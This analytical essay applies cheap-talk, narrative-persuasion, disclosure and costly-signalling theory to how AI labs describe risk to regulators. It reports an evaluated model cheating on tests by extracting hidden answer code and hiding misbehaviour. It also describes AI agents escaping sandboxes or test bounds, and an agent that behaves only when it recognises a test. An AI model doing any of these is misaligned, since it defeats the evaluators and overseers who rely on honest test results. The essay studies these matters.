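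There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the regulator ignores the lab and the lab, knowing this, doesn't try to be informative. Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on the most informative equilibrium, since both sides prefer it before they know the risk. But if enough people dismiss everything a lab says about danger as marketing, the lab has no reason to make its statements informative.

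### Two labs that agree and sound far apart

A second lab has the opposite bias and wants rules 1/20 looser than the regulator does. Its messages mirror the first lab's, with cut-offs at 0.533 and 0.867. If both labs hold the same belief and each speaks as though it were the only one, the regulator hears the following messages. Each figure in brackets is the strictness she would choose after hearing only that lab.

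| What both labs believe | Alarmed lab | Reassuring lab |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.133 | Low (0.067) | Low (0.267) |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | Medium (0.300) | Low (0.267) |
| 0.467 to 0.533 | High (0.733) | Low (0.267) |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | High (0.733) | Medium (0.700) |
| Above 0.867 | High (0.733) | High (0.933) |

If both labs believe 0.5, the alarmed lab sends its highest message and the reassuring lab sends its lowest. A regulator would estimate 0.733 from the first message alone and 0.267 from the second alone, so the labs seem far apart although they agree exactly. If she knows both biases, she can combine the messages. The alarmed lab's "high" rules out anything below 0.467 and the reassuring lab's "low" rules out anything above 0.533, so the truth must lie between those values. This is a narrower range than she could infer if both labs had said "high" or both had said "low".

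This depends on both labs seeing the same risk, which for AI is the least believable assumption in the model. Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe. A single lab could still report its best estimate in much the same way, but two labs may have different estimates. If the alarmed lab put the chance at 0.9 and the reassuring one put it at 0.1, they would send the same pair of messages as two labs that both put it at 0.5. The regulator would place the truth near 0.5 and conclude that the disagreement was strategic, when it was sincere.

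The same model gives some idea of how to weigh the two explanations. We can compare how often two labs would give the highest and lowest messages, with the alarmed lab giving the more alarming one, when they share one belief and when their beliefs are unrelated.

| Size of each lab's bias | If they share a belief | If their beliefs are unrelated | Likelihood ratio for real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
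| 1/20 | 7% | 28% | 4.3 |
| 1/10 | 40% | 49% | 1.2 |
| 1/5 | 80% | 81% | 1.0 |

A sharp public split is fair evidence that the labs really disagree if their biases are small, because labs that agreed would rarely produce one. If their biases are large, they would nearly always sound opposed, so a listener learns almost nothing from the split. Anyone who says the dispute between Amodei and Huang is real, or just for show, is relying on a guess about how large their biases are.

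The model also assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias. That seems roughly right for Nvidia, at least for the direction of its bias, but even the direction of Meta's is unclear. A listener who mistook a reassuring lab for an alarmed one would read its "low" as a risk near 0.067 instead of 0.267. From an experiment on recommendations from biased experts, Chung and Harbaugh concluded that disclosing the experts' incentives can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice.

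Allowing for a bias is even harder when the message is a plan. A regulator who hears "the risk is 0.55" can subtract an amount for the speaker's bias, but she can't do that with a three-step programme of evaluators, safety standards and treaties, and she may not know which other programme would suit her better. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and find an equilibrium where the expert gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the listener does better than the expert. AI policy is probably closer to the complex case, which is a reason to worry more about a lab's proposals than about the adjectives it uses to describe its results.

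### Labs that expect to be compared

The labs speak with each other in mind. Zuckerberg was answering Amodei, and both knew that legislators would read the two posts side by side. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) accept that a listener gains from a second expert if neither expert knows about the other. They ask what happens when the experts do know about each other and speak in turn, in public.

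If the experts lean in opposite directions, the listener still always gains, provided that at least one of them isn't an extremist. Experts who would each reveal nothing if consulted alone can together reveal the exact truth over part of the scale. If both are extremists, she learns nothing from either. Opposed experts never reveal everything in a single exchange, but the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that they can in a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal.

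If the experts lean the same way, the listener gains nothing from the more biased one. In Krishna and Morgan's example, the experts have biases of 1/40 and 1/9, and the listener ends up with four intervals divided at about 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339. By Crawford and Sobel's rule, the less biased expert alone could also give her four intervals, divided at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. That more even division would cut her average squared error to a third. Altman's endorsement of Amodei would therefore add little for a listener who thinks both men want tighter rules than she does. It would add more if OpenAI's staff saw things that Anthropic's did not, but the model assumes both experts know the same things.

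When experts speak at the same moment, complete honesty is possible in theory, roughly because the listener can punish them if their reports don't match. According to Blume and colleagues, Battaglini showed that when the experts have opposing interests and the question lies on a single scale, this requires the listener to draw implausible conclusions from a mismatch. Punishing mismatches would also be a strange way to treat AI labs, which may honestly disagree.

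Battaglini found a more robust way for a listener to learn the truth when a question has several dimensions. A biased expert usually shares the listener's interests on some dimension. Suppose a lab wants the rules on cyberattacks and on biological weapons to be stricter than the listener does, by the same amount for each. The lab has no reason to mislead her about which danger is greater, but she can't trust what it says about their combined size. A rival with a different mix of interests can supply the missing information. But if the rival wants both sets of rules looser by equal amounts, she can trust both labs only on which danger is greater, and still can't learn the total. The public dispute over AI is often close to this last case, since one side wants more caution in general and the other wants less.

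Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) confirmed in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that listeners can extract more information from two senders than from one. In a related experiment by Vespa and Wilson, which Blume and colleagues describe, this worked when each sender shared the listener's interest on one of the question's two obvious dimensions, but senders went back to exaggerating when the shared interest lay along a combination of them. A regulator would probably have to ask labs the right comparative question, because they are unlikely to find it for her.

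### Several audiences at once

A lab's statement reaches regulators, customers, investors and its own staff at the same time. In 1989, Farrell and Gibbons analysed a sender facing two listeners, and Blume and colleagues set out the possible outcomes. A sender who would mislead each listener in private may tell both the truth in public, because a lie that helps with one listener hurts with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Another possible outcome is subversion, in which a sender who would be honest with one listener alone stops being honest when a second can hear.

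Goltsman and Pavlov later extended the analysis to a continuous scale, so both effects can be measured. Suppose a lab wants legislators to be 1/20 more cautious than they would choose to be, and customers 1/20 less cautious. In private, it could send each group only three distinct messages. In a single public statement, it can report the exact risk, because any exaggeration would hurt it more with customers than it would help with legislators. If we replace the customers with investors whom the lab wants to be 1/4 less cautious, its average bias becomes 1/10 towards reassurance. It can then send only two messages, and it reports high risk only when the risk is above 0.7. Investors learn more from this than from a private meeting, which would have told them nothing, but legislators learn less than they would have in private.

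What a lab says in private may not be its real opinion. A private pitch to investors may be less honest than a public essay, because the lab doesn't have to worry about alarming regulators. And a lab that softened its warnings as a share sale approached might have held the same views as before but been addressing a different audience.

A bystander can also reduce how much the listener learns. In one example in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, a witness raises the sender's effective bias from δ to δ + δ², where δ measures the strength of the ties among those present. When δ is 0.08, the witness moves the bias from just below 1/12 to just above it, which leaves the listener with two messages instead of three.

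Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons' predictions experimentally, and adding a second listener had the predicted effect in the discipline and subversion cases. The assumption that everyone hears a single message fits AI labs less well. Labs write essays for the public, prospectuses for investors and testimony for legislators, and can adjust each one. Their audiences also respond to one another, whereas the listeners in these economic models care only about the facts and their own decisions. Investors, for example, care what regulators believe because regulation affects the value of their shares.

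### Reputation over time

A speaker who will be heard again has a reputation to protect, but Sobel showed in 1985 that this can merely delay a lie. In his model, the listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy builds trust by telling the truth while little is at stake, then lies when the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, a lab's accurate reports about minor incidents would be weak evidence that its statements in the month before a share sale are true.

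Listeners' suspicions can also distort what honest advisers say. Morris argued in 2001 that an unbiased adviser may avoid saying what a biased one would say, even when it is true, to keep her influence for later. In his model, when this worry about reputation is strong enough, even honest advisers convey no information. If people suspect that labs calling for rules want to shut out competitors, a lab that sincerely fears its models has a reason to sound calmer than it is. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great promise. That might be an example, though Amodei may equally just be an optimist.

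Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study experts who have no stake in the decision and only want to seem well informed. That motive alone means they can credibly convey only part of what they know. An expert who sees something surprising has reason to fear that listeners will doubt her before they doubt their existing beliefs. Krishna and Morgan mention earlier work by Ottaviani and Sørensen on experts who speak one after another, where later speakers may ignore their own information to appear correct. Several leaders took sides within a few days of Amodei's essay, and those who spoke later may have been choosing which group to be associated with.

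All this assumes that listeners eventually find out who was right. For AI catastrophe, they may learn very little. Suppose one lab announces a 20% risk over the next decade and another announces 2%. A safe decade would favor the second lab's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because the second lab gave that outcome a 98% probability and the first gave it 80%. A catastrophe might leave nobody able to judge the forecasts. Amodei risks more embarrassment with his fear of a huge botnet within six to twelve months, although he wrote only that it could happen.

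Repeated dealings can still help if the other side can respond to them. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, a sender and a receiver who meet repeatedly can reach an arrangement in which the receiver's action follows the truth exactly but is shifted toward what the sender wants by up to half his bias. For a lab with a bias of 1/20, the regulator would set rules at most 0.025 stricter than she would like. But this works best when both parties value later rounds almost as much as the present one, and a company about to go public has unusually high stakes in the present.

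### When lying has a price

Executives do have reasons to avoid false statements. Staff may leak their emails, shareholders may sue, and some people dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) falls between cheap talk and models of verifiable disclosure, where speakers may withhold facts but can't lie about them. Blume and colleagues describe a related model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which the speaker's penalty grows as his words depart further from the truth. Language becomes inflated in this model because everyone exaggerates, but a sophisticated listener who knows by how much can work out the truth.

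Suppose the penalty for lying is k times the square of the distance between the number a lab reports and the number it believes. Suppose also that the lab always adds c to the number it believes, and the regulator always subtracts c from the report. A slightly higher report would then bring the regulator closer to the strictness the lab wants, a gain proportional to b, but it would also increase the penalty, a loss proportional to k times c. The gain and loss balance when c = b/k. If b is 1/20 and k is 1/4, the lab adds 0.2. An alarmed lab that believes 0.5 therefore reports 0.7, and a reassuring lab with the same belief reports 0.3. Their reports differ by 0.4 even though their beliefs are identical, and the regulator can correct both reports to 0.5.

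The gap between the labs' public figures then depends on what they stand to gain and the penalty they face for lying, and it doesn't measure how far apart their beliefs are. It grows when the stakes rise, even if nobody has learned anything. A reader's correction for exaggeration breaks down near the ends of the scale. A lab that believes 0.9 can't say 1.1, so the highest claims bunch together and the reader can no longer tell them apart.

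Disliking lying has a different effect from disliking deceiving. The sender in *Truth and Deception* minds leaving the listener with a false belief but doesn't mind which words he uses, so he still can't make an exact report credible. If a sender instead minds saying something false, at some point he becomes unwilling to exaggerate further, so he can communicate the exact truth. A signed figure that a court might later examine is therefore better evidence than a speaker's general good character.

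Lying costs protect listeners less when some of them are naive. A trade journalist may know how much to discount a chief executive's warning, but a reader who sees the same warning in a headline may take it at face value. In Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model, such naive listeners are deceived. Competition between senders doesn't eliminate misreporting. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models two opposed senders who both face lying costs, and at least one of them misreports in some circumstances, even in equilibria where the listener always makes the right choice.

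A lab probably faces little, if any, penalty for lying about how it interprets a safety result. Anthropic would face a heavy penalty if it invented a break-in, because the three companies could deny it. The penalty for overstating what the break-in implies about 2030 would be small, since no email or log could prove the statement false unless it recorded a different opinion. A lab that can't safely lie about the facts can still choose among interpretations of them, so actions that require it to give something up may reveal more about what its leaders think than its statements do.

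### What people do in experiments

People tell the truth more than these models predict. Blume and colleagues review the experiments, in which the sender is given a number, the listener makes a choice, and both earn real money. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji found in an early test with four possible states that senders conveyed more when the two sides' interests were closer, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. Cai and Wang confirmed this, and also tested cases where the two sides' interests were so far apart that messages should have carried no information. Even then, senders told the truth and listeners trusted them more than the theory predicts.

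Senders tell more of the truth than theory predicts, but this doesn't necessarily help listeners. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers who knew the quality of an asset could tell buyers that it was low, medium or high, or send a blank message. More sales went through than theory predicted, but largely because buyers believed inflated descriptions and often paid more than the asset was worth. In Cai and Wang's experiment, average earnings were close to the theoretical prediction because truthful senders often weren't paired with trusting listeners. The most common message by far was "9", the highest on the scale.

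Conscience may explain some of the extra truth-telling, but strategy seems to explain more of it. Wang, Spezio and Camerer found that senders' pupils widened more when they told larger lies, which could mean guilt or just mental effort. Chung and Harbaugh found a limited aversion to lying in most of their subjects. But when Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate the two causes in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, they found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the ones that would pay best, given what the senders expected their listeners to do. Senders who tell the truth for that reason would stop if their expectations changed.

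Senders also like to be vague when they can. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters gave an informed leader a reason to hide the difference between a middling situation and a good one. Leaders who could use only precise words often lied and called the middling situation good. Those who could also be vague used vague words instead, and their followers failed to infer from the vagueness that the situation was middling. Altman's phrase "pace the frontier" is similarly vague. It names no limit or date, and a listener might reasonably ask whether he would have named them if he had wanted a particular limit by a particular date.

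The experiment by Minozzi and Woon comes closest to the labs' dispute. Two senders reported to one listener on a single scale from −100 to 100, and each sender's bias was private. Both senders consistently exaggerated, but much less than the models of limited reasoning that Minozzi and Woon tried would predict. Listeners did well by averaging the two messages. Over 24 to 32 rounds, however, the senders exaggerated more and more and communication broke down, and the labs' chief executives and press offices have had much more practice than those senders.

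## How can a lab slant its reading of data that everyone can see?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased speaker has influence because he knows something the listener doesn't. A lab that publishes the logs of a break-in loses most of that advantage, because regulators, customers and rivals can all read the same facts, but it can still tell them what those facts mean.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives a theory of how a speaker can influence a listener by offering a different explanation of known data. In the theory, the listener starts with a default explanation. She adopts the speaker's explanation if it makes the data at least as probable as her default does, and then updates her beliefs as though it were true.

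Schwartzstein and Sunderam's (2019) working paper of the same title gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that all five had the same chance of success would give the sixth a 57% chance. The entrepreneur tells her that "this time is different", because something changed after the second failure and only the last three count. His explanation fits the record better, giving it a probability of 8.3% against 1.7% for a constant success rate, so she accepts it and raises her forecast to 80%, even if the constant rate is correct. The entrepreneur could choose where to put the break because he had already seen the results.

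### The faulty contractor

Suppose a lab puts an agent through ten tests and the agent escapes its bounds in three of them. The public log shows that one outside contractor ran exactly those three. A regulator's default explanation is that the agent has a 30% chance of escaping in any test. Under that explanation, the probability of the exact pattern in the log is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.002.

The lab replies that the contractor's test environment was faulty, and that agents escape from it 90% of the time but from other environments only 5% of the time. On this explanation, the probability of seeing three escapes in the contractor's environment and none in the seven other tests is 0.9³ × 0.95⁷, or about 0.51. That is about 230 times higher than if the agent had a 30% chance of escaping in every test. A regulator who judges explanations only by how well they fit the data will accept the lab's,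 and will lower her estimate of the chance that the agent escapes from a sound test from 30% to 5%.

The story fits so well partly because the lab wrote it after seeing the results. There are 120 ways to pick three tests out of ten, so three random failures would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching one particular contractor's tests. But the log also records the machine, the day and the wording of each prompt. If such details define twelve different groups of three tests, there is a 10% chance that one of the groups matches the failures by luck, and the lab could then have blamed the machine or the day. The lab also chose the figures of 90% and 5% to suit the data. If the failure rates were instead unknown under both explanations, with every rate equally likely beforehand, the contractor story would fit only about 41 times better.

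The regulator can correct for this by asking how plausible the story was before the tests. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention this as a possible extension of their theory. Suppose she would have guessed that one contractor in 500 is this bad. Multiplying those odds by 230 gives the story a probability of about 31%, which is high enough to justify checking it but not believing it. She could then have other contractors run ten new tests. If the agent stays inside in all ten, the probability of the contractor story rises to about 91%. If it escapes from three, the probability falls to about 2%.

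An alarmed speaker can use the same log just as easily. He can say that the contractor built the only lifelike tests, and that the agent behaved in the other seven because it recognised them as tests.

| Explanation | Probability of the ten results | Chance of escape in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The same rate everywhere | 0.002 | 30% |
| Faulty contractor | 0.51 | 5% |
| Only the contractor's tests were lifelike | 0.51 | 90% |

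The alarming and reassuring explanations fit the log equally well but lead to opposite forecasts, so studying the log for longer can't show which is right. Ten clean results from artificial tests wouldn't help either, because we would expect them under both explanations. The regulator needs lifelike tests from a contractor whom nobody suspects. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the 2026 break-ins. His explanation has the same form as the one that blames a faulty contractor, and it needs the same kind of check.

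### How far a story can move its audience

A story that persuades a listener because it fits the finding can change her beliefs only by a limited amount. For her to adopt it, the finding must be at least as probable overall under the new story as under her default one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that her new belief in any possibility therefore can't exceed her old belief divided by the probability the finding had under her default story.

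Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a type of agent is dangerous. If the finding had a 50% probability under her default explanation, no story that fits the finding better than that explanation does can raise her belief above 10%. If the probability was only 10%, such a story could raise her belief to 50%. Speakers therefore have the most room to persuade when an incident is surprising. They also have more room when they tell an audience what it already tends to believe. Because this regulator is 95% confident that the agents are safe, the formula sets no limit on how far a speaker can reassure her. Someone who already feared the agents would be easier to alarm than she is.

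Releasing more data doesn't necessarily leave a lab less room to slant its interpretation. Facts with only one interpretation constrain a speaker, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a longer record of ambiguous facts helps the speaker, because the audience's default interpretation explains a long record less well. A lab that releases thousands of pages of ambiguous logs may make it easier for both itself and its critics to argue for their interpretations.

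Competition doesn't reliably help the listener either. Each speaker needs a story that fits better than his rival's, and the best-fitting stories make whatever happened look inevitable. A listener who accepts that an event was bound to happen learns nothing from it. When two or more speakers compete for a listener who will consider any explanation, it is always possible that she returns to what she believed before the finding. Two labs could argue for weeks about an informative break-in and leave the public's beliefs unchanged.

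The theory assumes that listeners can't think up their own explanations and that they ignore the speaker's motives. A regulator with her own engineers is better equipped than that. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased speakers, though the speakers' explanations must then fit the data better.

### Persuasion by story in experiments

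Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with pairs of advisers and investors recruited online. Each pair saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that its chief executive had changed at some point. The investor earned more for accurately estimating the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate.

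In one version of the experiment, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the adviser knew the true rates. In another of the same size, the adviser knew only what the investor knew, and the investor was aware of this. Cheap-talk theory predicts that advisers with no private information will have no influence, but these advisers still moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers.

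Barron and Fries then had investors choose between a human adviser's story and a computer's, without telling them which was which. When the computer's story was exactly true, investors still chose the human's 49% of the time, although two-thirds of the human advisers had a reason to mislead them. In later rounds, the computer's story always gave the true current success rate, and only the supporting details varied. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when those details fitted the record well than when the details were random.

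Barron and Fries tested three ways to protect investors: telling them what their adviser stood to gain, asking them to form their own view first, and hiding the company's record from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. Knowing the adviser's incentive seemed to help investors whose adviser lied, but it may have hurt those whose adviser was honest. About 30% of the stories from advisers with a reason to mislead were true. Similarly, someone who discounts everything a lab says because it has a stake in the results risks rejecting interpretations that are true.

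### Publishing some results and not others

A lab also has some control over which facts become public. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that staying silent can hurt a speaker when listeners can verify whatever the speaker publishes. Suppose a safety test gives each model a risk score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and labs want to look safe. If no lab published, a regulator would assume a score of 50, so every lab with a lower score would publish. The regulator would then assume that a silent lab scored between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so labs scoring below 75 would publish too. This continues until only a lab with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, so the regulator should treat silence as a sign of high risk.

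This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a silent lab has a result. Suppose there is an even chance that a lab never ran the test. Labs with bad scores can then hide among labs that never ran it. In equilibrium, labs publish scores below about 59 and the regulator assumes 59 when she hears nothing, so a lab that scored 95 looks far safer than it is. If labs had to register tests before running them, they could no longer hide this way.

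Bad news here means any result that would hurt the speaker's case. For a lab campaigning for strict rules, a reassuring result is bad news, so its silence about a test should make listeners less worried. If listeners don't know whether a lab favors strict rules, they can't learn much from its silence.

A lab can also have good reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to teach attackers how an exploit works. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood this informally as a check for confidential material, and said it had changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If an evaluator working under such terms says nothing about a danger, readers can't tell whether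 it found nothing or couldn't publish what it found.

### Choosing the test

A lab that publishes everything can still sway readers by choosing which test to run. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a speaker can gain this way, even when the listener knows exactly how the test works and always sees the result.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is safe, and will allow its release only if she is at least 80% sure. Without a test, she refuses. With a perfect test, she would approve the model 40% of the time. The lab instead picks a test that passes every safe model and one unsafe model in six. Safe models that pass make up 40% of all cases, and unsafe models that pass make up 10%. A model that passes is therefore 80% likely to be safe, which is just enough for her to approve it, so the lab gets approval half the time without anyone lying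 to her.

The same arithmetic applies to a campaigner who wants a legislator to restrict dangerous models. If the legislator thinks a model is 40% likely to be dangerous and will restrict it only if that probability reaches 80%, the campaigner's best test flags every dangerous model and one in six harmless ones.

This kind of influence has a limit, because the listener's beliefs after the test must average to her belief before it. Here she ends up at 80% half the time and at zero the other half, which averages to the 40% she started with. But the limit holds only if she knows the test's error rates, and for a new kind of AI test, perhaps nobody does.

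### One model, three scores

The rules for scoring a test are part of its design, and they can affect the result more than anything the model does. METR measures AI systems by their *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. The horizon was difficult to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

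| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so OpenAI's model was either somewhat behind it or far ahead, depending on which of METR's three figures is used. METR considered none of the three robust. *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, published by The Decoder, notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so any score in that range is unreliable.

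Each of the extreme scores can be defended. Counting a copied answer as a failure makes sense for measuring software skill, because the agent hasn't shown that it can do the work. But getting a result by breaking the rules is also an ability, and anyone worried about break-ins should care about it. It's unclear which figure OpenAI would prefer, since 11.3 hours might reassure a regulator and 270 hours might impress a customer. METR left less room for slant by keeping to its usual rule and publishing the alternative scores. It also judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but that judgment relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

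OpenAI's own report on the model allows a similar choice of what to emphasize. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI noted that this rate was higher than for earlier models but low in absolute terms. A speaker can quote the increase to alarm people or the low rate to reassure them.

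### What would expose a slant

A lab that says in advance what each possible result would mean can't adjust its interpretation to fit the data afterwards. If, before the tests, the lab in the invented example had called the contractor faulty and given its figures of 90% and 5%, the factor of 230 would have been strong evidence in its favour.

METR has partly committed in advance to how it would read future results. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It also said that if future models misbehaved much less, it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to avoid detection. But it did not say how large a drop would concern it, and a model that had really improved would look the same from outside as one that had learned to avoid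 detection. METR said outsiders would need deep access to a lab's internal systems to tell which had happened.

A lab can still slant how people read a result if it announces several interpretations in advance. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, shows in theory that a speaker who does this can push beliefs in one direction whatever happens, because each result makes a different story fit best. Suppose a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the lab offers her two stories before a test. One is that safe labs get a clean result 90% of the time and unsafe labs 50%. The other is that safe labs catch an escape 90% of the time and unsafe labs 50%, because unsafe labs miss more of them. She adopts whichever story makes the result more likely, so she ends up 64% sure that the lab is safe whether the test gives a clean result or catches an escape. With only one story,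 a regulator who followed Bayes' rule couldn't become more confident after both results.

In the experiments reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants most often gave full weight to whichever competing explanation fitted the data best. Those who weighed several explanations often did so in a biased way, and these biases frequently made them more certain whatever the data showed. To make a useful commitment, a lab therefore has to name a single interpretation and at least one result that would count against the lab.

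Even an advance commitment from the lab may not protect the audience directly. When Barron and Fries hid the company's record from advisers, the advisers couldn't tailor their stories to it, but the average investor did no better. A commitment probably helps because rivals and journalists can later compare it with what the lab says.

Critics can also check whether a lab judges its rivals' models by the same rule as its own. A lab might call cheating a failure when its own model does it and a dangerous capability when a rival's does, or blame the sandbox when its own model breaks out but blame the model when a rival's does. The lab may have an honest reason for the difference, since it has seen its own logs in full, but it should then be able to say which fact in them justifies it. Amodei does fairly well on this test because he mentioned Anthropic's break-outs alongside OpenAI's. However,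 a lab that wanted strict rules for the whole industry would also apply an alarming interpretation to every lab, and a chip maker could be equally reassuring about all its customers. To detect that kind of slant, critics would have to follow one speaker through many results and see whether he ever accepts one that goes against his interest.

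## What can a costly action reveal about a belief?

Critics who study only a lab's words may have to follow it for years to detect a slant. Its actions can provide quicker evidence, because some require a greater sacrifice than a lab would make just to keep up an appearance. A *costly signal* is an action that is worth the sacrifice only to someone who holds the belief it conveys. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using job applicants as his example. Employers can't see who is able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore show ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that the higher wage makes it worthwhile only for able students.

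The same condition applies to a lab that wants to show it is alarmed. In an invented example, delaying a new model by six months costs any lab $500 million in sales but removes the chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion. An alarmed lab puts that chance at 2%, so it values the protection at $200 million and expects the delay to have a net cost of $300 million. An unalarmed lab puts the chance at 0.1%, so it expects a net cost of $490 million. Each lab also considers what it would gain from seeming alarmed, such as recruits, customers and the goodwill of regulators.

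| Reward for seeming alarmed | Alarmed lab | Unalarmed lab | What a delay proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Launches | Launches | Neither lab delays |
| $400 million | Delays | Launches | The lab is alarmed |
| $600 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing |

Economists call the middle case a separating one, and it requires that:

**cost to an alarmed lab < reward for seeming alarmed < cost to an unalarmed lab**

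A large sacrifice isn't enough by itself to show that a lab is alarmed. A $1 billion gift to a university costs the same whatever the lab believes, so it is evidence of alarm only if alarmed labs value the resulting reputation more. A good signal can also stop working once people admire it. If customers and regulators start to reward delays with goodwill worth more than $490 million, unalarmed labs will delay too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the related criticism that proposals for voluntary safety measures tend to ignore the incentives that would lead a company to adopt them.

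A lab could show in the same way that it is calm about the risk. Suppose it promises to pay up to $5 billion for any harm its model does, without contesting the claims. A lab that sees a 0.1% chance of harm costing the full $5 billion expects to pay $5 million for it, while one that sees a 5% chance expects to pay $250 million. If the promise brings in $100 million of business, only the calm lab gains by making it. Zuckerberg's argument that liability already keeps labs careful would be more persuasive if his company volunteered for more liability. The promise still wouldn't show what the company thinks about disasters too large for it to pay for.

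### The diagnostic ratio

Real labs rarely meet the separating condition exactly. A lab that is not alarmed may delay a launch because the model isn't ready, and an alarmed lab may launch because it is short of cash. A more practical measure is the *diagnostic ratio*, which is the probability that a lab would take an action if its stated belief were sincere, divided by the probability that it would take the same action if it were pretending. This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule.

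Suppose a sincerely alarmed lab would delay a model 60% of the time, and a lab pretending to be alarmed would delay it 20% of the time. A listener who thought sincerity and pretence equally likely should be 75% sure of sincerity after a delay, because a sincere lab is three times as likely to delay. If the lab launches on time, she should be only 33% sure, because a sincere lab is half as likely to do that. An alarming essay might barely change her estimate, because both kinds of lab would publish it.

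If three independent actions each had a ratio of 3, the ratios would multiply to 27 and she would be 96% sure. But if a pretender would take all three as part of one publicity plan, the actions aren't independent, and the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

Even a very high ratio can't rule out motivated belief, because someone who has talked himself into alarm will sacrifice as much as someone who became alarmed through careful reasoning.

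### Four kinds of cost, and a quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if he backs down or breaks his word, and it describes four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
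|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promising to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment cost | In the future | Letting others verify AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though later conduct can offset it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

The classification comes from international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added installment and reducible costs to the two kinds scholars already recognised, then tested all four in experiments. Each kind could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The separating condition suggests one possible reason. A lab that fears hidden faults expects to get more use from an interpretable model than a lab that doesn't, so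 the investment has a lower net cost for it. By that reasoning, the cost of a testing facility is partly reducible too.

The report's case study of language models compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a long document on the risks of its model GPT-4. Researchers received the document well, but it was less effective as a broader signal of commitment to safety because ChatGPT's hugely successful release four months earlier overshadowed it. Anthropic held back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report treats that delay as an installment cost, which showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off among developers.

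The comparison is suggestive, but neither action is strong evidence of what the company believed. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used widely. If OpenAI didn't expect the launch to start a race, launching doesn't show that it was willing to start one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* similarly concludes that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, but a young company might also wait because its product needs work or because it wants a competitor to test the public's reaction first.

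Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was also on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by the New York Times, Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Signalling theory supports his claim, because a director who criticises her own company is speaking against its interest, which gives listeners more reason to believe her than to believe a competitor.

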